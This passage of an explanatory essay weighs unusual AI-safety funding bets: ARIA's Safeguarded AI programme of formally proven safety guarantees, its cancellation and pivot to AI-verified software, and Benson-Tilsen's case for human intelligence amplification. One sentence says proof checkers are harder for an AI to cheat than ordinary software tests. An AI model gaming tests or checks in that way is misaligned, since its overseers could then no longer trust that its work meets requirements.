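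Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was 60 times the size of its $500,000 grant to Helena, and it wrote about the OpenAI grant at length because of its size and unusual structure. For a smaller grant, a few sentences would be enough to explain how it could lead to a large success, why this grantee might achieve it, and roughly how likely that is. They would also let people judge the decision later. Policy changes usually have many advocates, so even a success in Helena's field wouldn't show whether the grant had made the difference.

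### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder that follows the ARPA model, explained its bet in detail. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed building AI systems with a mathematical limit on how likely they are to cause harm. He noted that very little research went into such guarantees because people commonly thought they were impossible, or at best too slow and not valuable enough.

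Dalrymple objected that evaluations can test only a finite number of prompts. An unsafe answer proves there is a problem, but a clean result provides little confidence about untested prompts. He wanted a guarantee that covered every condition in a defined range.

In his scheme, AI models first help experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise definition of harm. For example, the requirement might be that the AI system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Other AI models then train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that it meets the requirement. A program that is simple enough for people to verify then checks the proof, and the controller goes into use only if the proof passes. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, but they do have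 to trust the model of the world, because a proof about a grid with no faulty cables doesn't cover what happens when a cable fails.

The programme set out to challenge three common beliefs: that people can't formally specify real-world safety, that systems meeting such a specification would not be competitive, and that nobody would use them. Dalrymple thought disproving any one of these would be valuable, and disproving all three would reveal a path to safe transformative AI. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be 12.5%. His largest hope, which required more than these three successes, was that companies and governments would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with formal safety guarantees. He thought this was possible if the process took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained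 AI along the way.

He also thought success could do harm, because a method for making AI follow any specification would work for a malicious one too. The machine-learning work would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" while reducing accidents. He therefore wanted that work done in a secure environment, under an institution whose board would control what it released.

ARIA backed its *Safeguarded AI* programme with £59 million. According to the programme's funding page, £18 million of this was meant for a non-profit that would do the machine-learning work, and up to five teams would first get three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before those proposals were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He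 thought AI companies would soon produce many of the needed capabilities anyway, and he expected to choose none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

ARIA later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and moved towards cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that events had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In April 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents such handovers as part of the method. Directors usually serve three years, with a possible two more, and the deadline pushes them to cut projects that aren't working.

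In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out a new programme thesis that moves the £18 million into open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on the original scheme has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can prove that real software and hardware are secure, including code that runs on millions of Android devices.

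This is a safer bet than the one ARIA started with. Ammann recounts that an earlier American defence programme had already shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, even aboard a helicopter with people in it. But the work of verification grew too quickly with the size of the system. AI may now greatly reduce that work. In the latest call for proposals, teams work in eight-week sprints and outside testers attack each finished system, so ARIA should soon find out what works. Secure software is valuable, but a safe route to superhuman AI would be worth much more.

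The case supports the argument for staged funding, since ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before paying for most of it. It also shows that a technical bet can become outdated less than two years after publication. Nobody can say whether the cancelled team would have built something that AI companies will not. The companies may well develop the ability to write proofs but not use it to restrain their own systems.

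The risk of helping the wrong people has also changed. Dalrymple originally wanted to keep the machine-learning results secure, but the tools are public, and he hopes frontier companies will train models with them. A proof checker's feedback is harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. He calls this a win for both sides, though it could also help companies build more capable systems sooner. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects other people to develop its most important applications after that.

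### Human intelligence amplification

The main example in *Let's fund weird AI safety projects* is human intelligence amplification. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the most persistent advocates of amplification, thinks that aligning AI is probably extremely difficult. He argues that humanity would have a better chance with more brainpower, though perhaps still not a good one. He is mainly interested in what he calls strong amplification, which would let people become geniuses if they chose to.

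His assessment of the main approaches is fairly pessimistic about most of them.

| Approach | What it would do | Main difficulty, in Benson-Tilsen's view |
|---|---|---|
| Reprogenetics | Let parents make genetic choices for their future children | Helps only people who aren't born yet, and is slow to improve by trial and error |
| Gene editing in adult brains | Change genes linked to cognitive ability | Getting the editing tools into the brain, and effects that may work only during childhood |
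| Reprogramming brain cells | Return adult neurons to a more youthful, flexible state | Could damage existing mental structures or cause mental illness |
| Brain interfaces | Connect a brain to computers, other brains or extra tissue | No clear way to make enough connections, or to turn them into much more intelligence |
| Brain emulation | Run a working copy of a brain on a computer | Very hard, and too dangerous |

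He favours reprogenetics because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain produces intelligence. Researchers can look for genetic variants that are more common in people who do well on cognitive tests, and parents could then select for them. Reprogenetics could also reduce the risk of disease, which gives people with no interest in AI a reason to develop the technology.

The obvious objection to reprogenetics is the delay. If the technology took ten years and the first children needed another 20 to grow up, the chance that they would be ready before transformative AI would be only 1.6% if the median wait for AI were five years, and 35% if it were 20. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think anybody should be confident in short timelines, and he considers a pause in AI development important. A pause that stopped AI progress for 20 of those 30 years would raise the chance under the five-year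 median from 1.6% to 25%. For somebody with short timelines, reprogenetics is therefore worth much more if a campaign for a pause is likely to succeed, so a funder can't sensibly judge the two separately.

Benson-Tilsen has also published a case that amplification could increase the danger from AI. The most direct worry is that smarter people would be better both at building powerful AI and at making it safe. If amplification sped up both kinds of work by the same factor, whichever was going to finish first would still finish first, so the benefit depends on helping safety more. That could happen if safety needs rare insights while AI companies can make progress by buying more computing power, or if wiser people were quicker to recognise the danger and stop. But amplification could instead help AI development more, since AI companies pay extremely well and would compete hard for the most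 talented people.

Benson-Tilsen also lists risks that have little to do with AI: harm to the people who use the technology, fraudulent marketing, misuse, and access limited to a few. He thinks a project that ignored these concerns would be a kind of betrayal of society, and would probably fail because it would lose talent, money and the goodwill of regulators.

At least one funder has taken up the idea. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a themed round on "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" and expected to give $2 million to $4 million through it, equivalent to 6% to 12% of the total it recommended in its 2025 round. Benson-Tilsen is one of several recommenders. The round weakens the LessWrong author's claim that nobody seriously discusses such projects at the level of grantmaking, at least for the post's main example, although it comes from a single fund known for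 favoring unusual ideas. Applications closed on 8 July, so any grants are too recent to have shown results.

Benson-Tilsen's advice to applicants comes close to what Helena's critic wanted. An ideal application would explain how a specific technology could greatly increase intelligence, describe how to build it, identify the main obstacles, and propose work on one of them. He doesn't expect anyone to do all of this, and he is happy to support dull laboratory work given a good argument that it matters. Funders would have to wait decades to learn whether people with increased intelligence made AI safer, but they could find out within a few years whether a grant had produced a better way to deliver gene-editing tools to the brain, or a test that distinguishes real gains in intelligence from the effects of sleeping well.
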